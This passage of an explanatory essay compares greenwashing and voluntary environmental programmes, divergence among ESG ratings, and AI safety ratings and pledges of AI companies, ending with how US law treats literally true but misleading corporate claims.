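Lyon said the companies were "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules", not lying. The rules let a company report on a single project instead of the whole business. Suppose a utility upgrades an old boiler, which saves 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and opens a new gas plant, which adds 900,000. It can truthfully report a reduction of 100,000 tonnes in a year when its total emissions rose by 800,000. A company could also choose its own baseline, even a hypothetical one, and so report a reduction from a level it had never emitted.

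The participants tended to be large utilities with growing demand, which is a partial defence because a utility that supplies more electricity may emit more in total even while each unit gets cleaner. But Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output) changed over time. In 2006 the department began to require company-wide figures, which removed the easiest way to report only favourable results.

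Selective disclosure is usually hard to measure because it requires knowing what a company left out. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis and Toffel measured it for 4,750 public companies in 45 countries. They bought estimates of each company's environmental damage from Trucost, a research firm, and calculated two ratios. The first is the share of relevant indicators, such as individual pollutants, that the company published. The second is the share of its total damage that the published indicators represented.

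In their example, a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of the damage it does. The difference, 0.30, is its selective disclosure score. A reader who counted the published figures would think the company very open, although the five pollutants it left out caused almost half of the damage.

Companies that did more damage were less selective in what they disclosed, which Marquis and Toffel attribute to the closer scrutiny such companies face. This pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per head and better protection of civil liberties, although neither factor had a detectable effect by itself. Companies with a foreign stock listing were also less selective. The average score was below zero for companies with and without a foreign listing, so the typical company revealed a little more of its serious damage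 than a count of indicators would suggest. The score doesn't measure overall openness, however, because a company that published nothing scored zero, the same as one that published everything.

Researchers also disagree about whether cleaner companies publish more about the environment. Lyon and Montgomery describe two studies in which companies with worse toxic emissions disclosed more, and another in which companies with better records did. A customer therefore can't infer much about a company's pollution from how much it publishes.

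### Joining a programme

Responsible Care is probably the closest environmental parallel to an AI safety pledge. The US chemical industry created the program in 1989, when the industry's reputation was suffering after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

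The codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association hadn't expelled any company for falling short.

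King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Facilities had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with the total they expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. In some of their models members improved significantly more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when they controlled for stable differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that the programme didn't make its members improve faster.

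Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully, and they may have become better at preparing for accidents, which the data didn't cover. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards the companies outside it.

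Investors can make a similar pledge by signing the Principles for Responsible Investment, which commit them to taking environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account when they invest. By the end of 2021, the Principles had almost 4,000 signatories, managing more than $120 trillion. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared signatories' shareholdings with those of other institutions, using ESG ratings of the companies they held.

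| Group of signatories | Portfolio ESG score compared with non-signatories |
|---|---|
| Outside the US, all | Higher by 13% of a standard deviation |
| Outside the US, reporting that they apply ESG strategies to all their shares | Higher by 17% |
| US, all | No better |
| US, reporting no use of ESG issues at all | Lower by 26% |

Even the differences outside the US are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 13% of a standard deviation means that a randomly chosen signatory will outscore a randomly chosen non-signatory about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The scores are also debatable, since agencies often rate the same company differently.

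US signatories attracted more money from investors after joining, and they were more likely to join after a spell of poor returns, which suggests a commercial motive. Gibson Brandon and colleagues also considered the explanation that US signatories buy low-rated companies and then push them to improve, but found no sign of this in later scores. Legal uncertainty is a more plausible explanation. American fund managers weren't sure that the law let them consider ESG issues. After Britain's Law Commission clarified in 2013 that British law allowed this, British signatories improved relative to other British investors.

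Privacy seals are an even worse case. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, studied websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of these seals. An earlier post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports on a sample of more than 500,000 sites. SiteAdvisor, a website safety service, rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

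Most certified sites were still trustworthy. But if few of the sites in the sample had the seal, its likelihood ratio as evidence of a trustworthy site was about 0.45, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly more wary. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value.

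TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said its standards concerned privacy and informed choice, whereas SiteAdvisor rated safety, so a site could honestly meet one standard and fail the other. Visitors who saw a seal from a "trust" authority probably didn't make this distinction. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

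### Certificates with better results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, as ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI management systems. Lyon and Montgomery summarise several studies of whether ISO 14001 certification indicates better environmental performance.

The most encouraging study is by Potoski and Prakash (2005), who examined more than 3,700 US facilities and found that the certified ones complied better with environmental regulations. Because the study is large and measures a real outcome, it is good evidence that voluntary standards are not always empty. Obeying the law is a fairly modest achievement, but customers and regulators would both want to know which facilities do it.

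Studies in other countries found different results. A study of more than 80,000 facilities in Mexico found that certification had no measurable effect on compliance. In Canada, a researcher closely studied nine certified organisations and found that most treated certification as a ritual for impressing outsiders.

Organisation theorists call this decoupling: formally adopting a policy or certificate without changing daily practice. An auditor can find the right manuals, training records and a manager with the right title while the people running the plant work as they did before. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that the environmental benefits of ISO 14001 depend on how well a facility implements it. This could help explain the mixed results, since an average across certified facilities includes those that held the certificate without putting the standard into practice.

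A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same problem, because the certificate's value probably depends on whether engineers use the certified management system when a launch is late.

### Selecting good members and improving weak ones

A programme can make membership informative by attracting better companies or by improving the companies that join. These effects can easily be opposed, as when a programme attracts worse companies but improves them.

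Suppose companies have safety scores out of 100, and those outside a programme average 60. The programme attracts companies that average 40, because they most need the good publicity. It improves each company's score by 10 points, but its members still average only 50, so membership is a bad sign. This may be how TRUSTe could require changes from every site and still certify a group that was worse than average.

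| Programme | Did it attract better companies? | Did members improve more than others? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | No, they were dirtier for their sector | No |
| US greenhouse gas registry | It attracted large, growing utilities | No significant effect on carbon intensity |
| Principles for Responsible Investment, outside the US | Apparently not by much | Yes, a little |
| Principles for Responsible Investment, US | No | No |
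| TRUSTe seal | No, certified sites were worse | Unknown |

The third row is partly an inference. Investors outside the US raised their scores by about 14% of a standard deviation after signing, roughly the whole gap between signatories and other investors. So most of them probably scored much like other investors when they joined and improved slightly afterward.

The more effective programmes have mainly outside pressure in common. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King draws on this research, they use the threat of regulation or the power of campaign groups to discipline their members. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to revise their rules. Lyon and Montgomery cite similar evidence from two programmes in Mexico, where success depended on strict standards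 and on penalties for members that didn't meet them.

Trade associations can't easily impose such penalties by themselves. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The chemical industry eventually brought in outsiders. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a modernised management system and a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King credits the research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

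The date of joining can also be informative. Early members of Climate Leaders, a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, cut their emissions more than non-members, while late joiners didn't. US investors who signed the Principles but did nothing about them were also more likely to have joined late. Likewise, companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored well above those that signed in September. Early joiners may believe in a programme or already do most of what it requires, while later ones may join because staying out has begun to look bad. A list of signatories would therefore be slightly more useful if it included dates.

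Research on carbon offsets adds to the evidence on outside scrutiny. A company buys an offset, or credit, to pay for a reduction in emissions somewhere else. The premise is that one credit compensates for one tonne of emissions (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026, *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*). Sehoon Kim (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, studied how companies reacted when an agency lowered their ESG rating for reasons outside their control. Companies that would have found it expensive to cut their own emissions used more offsets instead, which may be sensible. But companies with little outside scrutiny of their climate claims, or without managers and committees responsible for climate matters, used larger quantities of cheap, low-quality offsets.

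Two such companies can both truthfully say that they offset 100,000 tonnes, even if one bought credits from a well-monitored project and the other bought the cheapest available. Alder's and Birch's auditors present the same problem, except that offsets have prices, which give outsiders a rough clue to their quality.

A utility with bad figures could stay silent under the voluntary registry, but it can't when disclosure is compulsory. Delmas, Shimshack and Montes found in *Mandatory Information Disclosure Policy* that when US electricity companies had to disclose information, the average share of fossil fuels fell and the share of clean fuels rose. The programmes also had unintended consequences.

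### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Critics of AI companies have borrowed the idea under the name safety-washing, meaning communication that gives people an overly favourable view of a company's AI safety conduct. The term suggests that outsiders could compare a company's claims with its actual safety conduct. Researchers could make that comparison for the utilities because they had fuel records that the utilities hadn't selected, and for the chemical companies because members and non-members had to report the same toxic releases. Nobody has equivalent records for AI developers, and there is no agreed measure of AI safety for such records to use.

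Measurements of pollution are imperfect. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, reports on a study of 724 companies from the S&P 500 index. The companies often revised their own greenhouse gas figures, usually upwards. Toxicity is even harder to measure. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with two alternatives and found correlations of only 0.43 and 0.13, so experts were far from agreeing on which chemicals were worst. But because King and Lenox had the releases in pounds for every facility, they could repeat their analysis with the least similar set of weights, and their findings didn't change.

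For AI, both the weights for comparing risks and the quantities they apply to are missing. Suppose Birch publishes results for 22 of the 27 safety tests it ran on a model. An outsider who knew about all 27 could calculate the first of Marquis and Toffel's ratios, 81%. To calculate the second, the outsider would need to know how much of the model's total risk the five unpublished tests concerned. If one of those five measured how much the model helps people make biological weapons, it could matter more than the other 26 together, but experts disagree about how much more.

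Test results can also mislead when they are true. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise closely with a model's general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The choice between reporting a rate and a total can also mislead, much as it did with the utilities. If Birch's old model complied with 2% of one million dangerous requests, and its new model complies with 1% of five million, Birch can say that it halved the failure rate even though the number of dangerous answers rose from 20,000 to 50,000.

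Outcomes are of limited help because the worst ones are rare. King and Lenox left accidents out of their analysis of chemical companies for this reason. Suppose Alder has a 1% chance of a catastrophic incident each year and Birch has a 4% chance. After five years, Alder has a 95% chance of a clean record and Birch has an 82% chance. The claim "We have never had a catastrophic incident" would then be less than 1.2 times as likely to be true of Alder as of Birch, even though Birch's annual risk is four times as high.

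People who accuse AI companies of safety-washing have a reasonable case. These companies have the same opportunities that the utilities and chemical companies had, including flexible criteria, freedom to choose what they publish and few penalties, and at least some have probably taken advantage of them.

But an accusation of safety-washing needs evidence too, and the lack of a measure makes it as hard to prove as the claim being criticized. Accusations can also make companies say less. In an economic model that Lyon and Montgomery describe, when activists threaten to punish greenwashing, companies with good reputations communicate less and those with bad reputations disclose everything. Silence from the better companies would be especially harmful in AI, where outsiders' main evidence is what companies publish. Critics therefore do more good by showing that a particular sentence misleads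 people about a particular fact, such as which models it covers, than by accusing a whole company of safety-washing.

Stricter requirements would make such disputes easier to settle, but companies could meet them without making AI safer. Lyon and Montgomery describe a second form of decoupling, in which an organisation does what it promised but doesn't achieve the goal. Their example is using biofuels to reduce global warming, which may not help. One of the researchers they cite argues that enforcing specific practices can make this problem worse in fields where cause and effect are hard to trace. AI safety is such a field. A rule requiring six weeks of outside testing would make companies' claims easier to check and compare, but the testers might spend those weeks looking for the wrong things.

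The environmental research also may not show how well a pledge among six companies will work, because Responsible Care had well over a hundred members. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the US nuclear industry regulates itself, apparently with much more success. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. The institute also had the support of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The White House accord also has few members, but they compete intensely, and nothing in the reported text requires an auditor who finds a serious problem to tell a regulator.

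## Why do ratings of the same company disagree?

People who can't learn much from a company's own claims can look for an independent rating. Investors have done this since the 1980s with ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. By 2022 there were more than 140 ESG raters worldwide, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026). Two raters often disagree about the same company, for reasons that also apply to the newer ratings of AI companies.

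### How far apart the raters are

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. It measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99.

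If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will disagree about which of two randomly chosen companies is better almost a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, they would disagree less than 5% of the time.

Disagreement between raters is a bigger problem for investors who want only the best companies. *Aggregate Confusion*, in the 2020 draft by Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, lists only 15 companies that all six raters placed in their top fifth, although each rater's top fifth contained about 184. Unrelated ratings would almost certainly have produced no such companies, so the raters do agree to some extent.

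Credit raters agree more than ESG raters do because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow mature reporting standards. ESG performance has no agreed definition, and companies have had much more freedom over what to report. The disagreement among ESG raters probably has little to do with companies shopping for a flattering rater, because investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas the rated company pays for a credit rating.

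Raters disagree even on simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet raters' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. Two of the raters tended to reach opposite conclusions about lobbying.

### Scope, measurement and weight

A rating is roughly a weighted sum of scores in different categories:

**rating = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ**

Each C is the rater's score for the company in one category, such as water use or labour practices, and each w is the weight the rater gives that category. Two raters may cover different categories (scope), score the same category differently (measurement), or give the categories different importance (weight).

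Any of these can reverse the order of two companies. Suppose a rater judges AI companies on outside testing and security. Alder scores 80 for testing and 60 for security, while Birch scores 50 and 70. The first row of the table gives this rater's results, and each of the others changes one thing:

| What the rater does | Alder | Birch | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts testing and security equally | 70 | 60 | Alder |
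| Changes the weights, so that security counts for 80% | 64 | 66 | Birch |
| Widens the scope to include published policies, where Alder scores 40 and Birch 90, and counts all three equally | 60 | 70 | Birch |
| Measures testing by the number of outside teams instead of the weeks they get, so that Alder scores 40 for it and Birch 70 | 50 | 70 | Birch |

A customer worried mostly about theft could reasonably prefer the rater that emphasises security, and one who wants to read a company's policies could prefer the rater that includes them in its score. The disagreement about testing is more troubling because both raters say they are scoring the same thing. Perhaps Alder gives one team of specialists three months, while Birch now gives five teams a day each. At least one of the two scores must be a poor guide to how thoroughly outsiders test the models.

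To find out which source of disagreement matters most for ESG ratings, Berg and colleagues obtained all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories. The water category, for instance, has eleven indicators, including one rater's measure of water recycling and another's of water-related risks. They then estimated how much weight each rater gave each category. These estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in a rater's scores, so a weighted sum of the categories describes well how raters arrive at their scores.

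"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" splits the difference between each pair of raters into three parts. Scope is the part that comes from categories only one rater covers. Measurement is the part that remains in the shared categories when both raters are given the same weights. Weight is the remainder. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

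The shares of disagreement due to scope and measurement varied a lot between pairs of raters. KLD and MSCI have the same owner and probably use much the same data, so scope accounted for 81% of the difference between their ratings and measurement for 17%. Moody's ESG and Refinitiv have similar views of what ESG covers, and measurement accounted for 79% of the difference between their ratings.

Differences in measurement, weight and scope can all contribute to the disagreement over a single company. Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold half a standard deviation above average, and KLD rated it more than one below, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. In the 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues traced 0.77 of this gap to measurement, 0.42 to weight and 0.41 to scope. About a third of the gap came from one category, remuneration, where KLD gave Barrick a much lower score than Refinitiv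 did.

The exact shares of disagreement depend on how broadly the researchers define a category. If a category could contain only identical indicators, the raters would have no categories in common, and all their disagreement would come from scope. When Berg and colleagues used 26 broader categories from a standards body, the measurement share rose to 60%. With a different statistical method, scope contributed as much as measurement. Weight contributed little each time, so investors who chose their own weights would still face most of the disagreement.

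### When one opinion affects every score

Raters' measurements differ partly because a rater's general opinion of a company seems to affect the scores it gives on particular topics. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, also known as the halo effect. A rater that thinks unusually well of Alder's security will probably also score Alder's testing and its treatment of whistleblowers more generously than other raters do.

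The company and category being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores. Adding which rater judged the company raised this to 62%.

One likely cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies, not topics, so the same person judges a company's pollution, pay and board. Another is the questionnaires that some raters send out. S&P Global told Berg and colleagues that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if the company left the corresponding question blank, however well it performs. A company that ignores questionnaires can therefore get low scores on many unrelated topics.

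Errors are harder to remove when a rater has a general bias for or against a company, because the bias pushes all the company's scores in the same direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out when the rater adds up dozens of categories.

### More disclosure can mean more disagreement

Berg suggested in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* that raters might agree more about companies that publish more. If a company doesn't publish how many women it has in management, for example, raters will use another figure as a proxy, which may not match the truth.

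Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, and more about the same company when it disclosed more. The study covered 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics, and Bloomberg's scores for how much each company disclosed.

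That could still be a coincidence if, say, companies with complicated problems also publish more. But when a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies tended to rise relative to disagreement about other companies. This is better evidence that disclosure increased disagreement, because the affected companies hadn't chosen to publish more.

One example is Workday, the software company that later called NIST's AI framework a "concrete benchmark". When Workday adopted new reporting guidelines for its 2015 fiscal year, its sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

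Christensen and colleagues think this happens because raters treat missing information alike. If most companies in an industry publish their injury rates and one doesn't, raters tend to assume it is doing badly. If hardly any company publishes them, raters assume each is about average. Once a company publishes its injury rate, fatal accidents and lost working days, each rater has to choose between these figures and decide what counts as good. In the version published in 2022, Christensen and colleagues also report that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies, and that disclosure seems to widen the disagreement more for outcomes.

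CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) links more disclosure to less disagreement, the reverse of what Christensen and colleagues found. The evidence from compulsory disclosure makes their result hard to dismiss, but the effect may well depend on what companies publish and in what format.

Even if they are right, companies shouldn't publish less. Three raters who all assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing will agree without knowing anything about it. An investor would learn more from three informed opinions that differ, especially if each rater explained which figures it had used.

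### Should raters agree?

Rating agencies can reply that they are answering different questions. Pajuste (2019) quotes two of them in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, a discussion of Christensen and colleagues' paper. FTSE Russell says its ratings support alignment with the United Nations' development goals, while MSCI says its ratings are meant to measure a company's resilience to long-term financial risks. An oil company that has prepared well for a carbon tax could deserve a good score for resilience and a bad one for its contribution to the UN's goals.

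This is a good defence of differences in scope and weight. Berg and colleagues accept it and add that varied opinions may be desirable because investors have different priorities. But scope and weight account for only 44% of the divergence, and the rest arises in categories that both raters cover.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all raters use one method, since this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators instead harmonise what companies disclose and require raters to map their data to a common set of categories. Investors could then see where two raters differ and replace one rater's data on a topic with another's.

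The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings, which applies from July 2026, also leaves raters free to choose their methods. Raters based in the EU need authorisation from its markets regulator and must explain their methods publicly. They must state whether a rating assesses financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose the weight of each. These rules should make differences in scope and weight much easier to see. Differences in measurement will be harder to trace, because a reader would need to compare the raters' data for each category as well as their general methods.

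### Three assessments of the same AI companies

The AI Safety Index is the closest AI equivalent to an ESG rating. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

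Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, each a C. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

In this index, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The six domains then count equally toward the overall score, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weights all the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator affects the overall score 2.5 times as much as each information sharing indicator.

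Four of the nine companies also appear in both Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues. The ranks in the first and last columns are among these four:

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, evidence to the end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: text of the safety framework, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall safety practice, evidence to June 2026 |
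|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% (2nd) | 34% (highest of 12 companies) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 83% (1st) | Below 34% | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google | 77% (3rd) | Below 34% | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | No more than 73% (4th) | Below 34% | 1.32 (4th) |

A journalist could truthfully report that Anthropic got 80%, 34% or a C+ for safety, because the ratings used different standards. Wang and colleagues judged companies against their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written policies against the much stricter standards of older high-risk industries.

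The ranks agree much better. Anthropic is first or second each time, and the White House study and the index differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because two random rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six.

The evidence for the White House study and the evidence for the index are eighteen months apart, which complicates every comparison between them. Companies changed their models and policies in that time, so some of the differences in ratings may reflect changes at the companies rather than differences in how they were rated.

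Weighting the domains differently probably doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. In the index, Anthropic is ahead in five domains and OpenAI is ahead only in risk assessment, where both got a C+. OpenAI would come first only if a reader largely ignored the four domains in which Anthropic has the better letter grade.

Differences in scope probably explain some of the disagreement. The two companies are furthest apart in governance and accountability, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. That domain covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers, which weren't among the White House commitments. The index also includes military use and performance on safety benchmarks.

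Wang and colleagues, in turn, scored the protection of model weights, which the institute left out because companies rarely disclose enough about it. This omission helps companies such as Meta, which Wang and colleagues gave a zero for weight protection. The companies rated also differ slightly, since Wang and colleagues scored Google and the index covers Google DeepMind.

Some differences in scope reflect values. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban would be a mistake won't want this indicator in the rating, and better data can't settle whether it belongs there.

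### Where the measurements differ

Differences in measurement are clearest for safety frameworks, because the index takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked. The two assessments therefore cover nearly the same things, but the institute's own reviewers decide the index's grades. Anthropic came first in both, with 34% from Stelling and colleagues and a B- from the index. Most people would consider a B- decent and 34% a fail. The two groups read different versions of Anthropic's policy, so some of the gap may be real, but much of it probably comes from how strictly each group marks.

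Their agreement that Anthropic is best is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SaferAI gave the institute both its indicators and the evidence behind them. The two assessments are therefore more like those of KLD and MSCI than those of two independent raters.

The index's reviewers also had to rate companies without a framework, which Stelling and colleagues left out. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published one, but each got a D- in this domain, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published a framework, got only a slightly better D. A reviewer who counted only what companies themselves had written would probably have rated xAI further above the other two.

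Questionnaires may affect scores here, as they do in ESG ratings. Five companies returned the institute's survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. They are also the top five in the index. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition when it stopped returning the survey.

Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to answer questions about them. Reviewers may also mark silent companies down, and whether a company returned the survey is itself one of the indicators. The effect can't be very simple, because Alibaba Cloud didn't respond and finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. As with ESG ratings, raters may agree about the companies at the bottom partly because they all make the same assumption about silence.

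There may be a rater effect too. Anthropic's lead in five domains could mean that it does consistently better work, that reviewers who think well of the company grade it generously throughout, or both. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't run the test that Berg and colleagues used.

Grades from different editions are also hard to compare. Since the previous index, the institute has added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer has joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C may reflect its conduct, these changes, or both.

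### Does signing the EU code go with a better score?

Despite these problems, the index offers a rough test of a conformity claim. If signing the EU's Code of Practice is a sign of strong safety practice, companies that signed should tend to score higher. These are the results for the index's six American and European companies:

| Company | Position on the EU code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed all three chapters | 2.66 |
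| OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed all three chapters | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused to sign | 1.32 |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Signed all three chapters | 0.33 |

If we count a C or better as strong practice, all three strong companies signed the whole code, and so did one of the three weaker ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. For signing at least the safety chapter, the ratio is only 1.5, because xAI, another of the weaker companies, signed that chapter. Signing at least the safety chapter is therefore weaker evidence of strong practice than signing the whole code, even though that chapter concerns safety most directly. With only six companies, a single decision could change either ratio a lot.

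The test is slightly circular, since signing the code is one of the index's ten indicators on information sharing. But if reviewers weight those ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this one would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score, which wouldn't change the order of these six companies.

Mistral is the most surprising case because it signed the full code but scored lowest of the nine companies. Both the signature and the score could be fair. The code requires signatories to give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office, while the institute's reviewers relied on public documents and survey answers, and Mistral didn't return the survey. Mistral could therefore have given the office a framework that the reviewers never saw. The index also covers matters outside the code, such as a company's strategy for existential risk, a risk that Mistral's leaders have played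 down.

Secrecy only partly explains Mistral's low grades, however. The company also got an F for current harms, a domain that includes its models' results on safety benchmarks, and the institute called those results weak. Outsiders can run such benchmarks even if a company doesn't publish its policies.

xAI's low score is harder to reconcile with its signature. The index gave it a D- for risk assessment and a D for its safety framework, which are both central to the one chapter it signed. Its framework is public, so the reviewers could read it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a decision about deployment. That doesn't prove that xAI has broken the code, because the reviewers were applying their own standards and the Commission decides what the code requires. But a customer who took the signature to mean that xAI had such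 a procedure would, if the institute is right, be mistaken.

Meta refused to sign any of the code but scored higher on the index than Mistral and xAI. A customer who ranked the three companies by how much of the code they had signed would get the reverse of the index's order.

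## When does the law treat a true claim as misleading?

Suppose a customer buys Birch's model because Birch announced that it had hired an independent external auditor, and then finds out that the auditor only read some policy documents. The announcement was accurate, but that may not protect Birch. Lawyers call a statement a half-truth if it is literally accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. Consumer law and securities law can treat half-truths as deception.

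### What customers and investors would assume

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the test it summarised in the Federal Register (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do about a product. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall "net impression", and a company must prominently display any qualification needed to avoid misleading people. The FTC also considers it deceptive for a company to omit information needed to keep its own statement from misleading people.

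This test covers much of what Grice called implicature. The FTC doesn't have to prove that Birch intended to mislead anyone, but it would have to show that reasonable customers took "independent external auditor" to mean someone who had examined the models, and that this affected their decision to buy. A survey like the one on the word "green" could help show how customers understood the phrase.

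Investors have similar protection. The leading decision on claims about compliance is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. In the registration statement that US law required for its public share offering, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued over its statement about compliance.

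Omnicare argued that "we believe" describes only the speaker's state of mind. The court partly agreed. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong. But a company can still be liable in two situations:

- It didn't sincerely hold the opinion.
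- It left out material facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement.

Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The company may sincerely believe it, but investors would assume that it had asked somebody. Berman Tabacco's *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability* quotes the line "Literal accuracy is not enough" from the opinion. The court also said that a company doesn't have to mention every fact that counts against its opinion, and that investors have to identify the particular facts it left out. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

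Birch's chief executive could sincerely write, "We believe our controls comply with the White House accord." If nobody at Birch had compared the controls with the accord, the sentence would have the same fault as Kagan's example.

The part of securities law at issue in Omnicare covers only registration statements, so it doesn't apply to a safety page. But AI companies are starting to file registration statements. Anthropic had filed one by late October 2026, when it was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The Omnicare rule applies to any opinion Anthropic gave in that document about its own compliance.

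### Why a vague claim is safer

Companies can often avoid this kind of liability by being less specific. Courts call praise "puffery" when it is so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), a federal appeals court applied this idea to statements about compliance.

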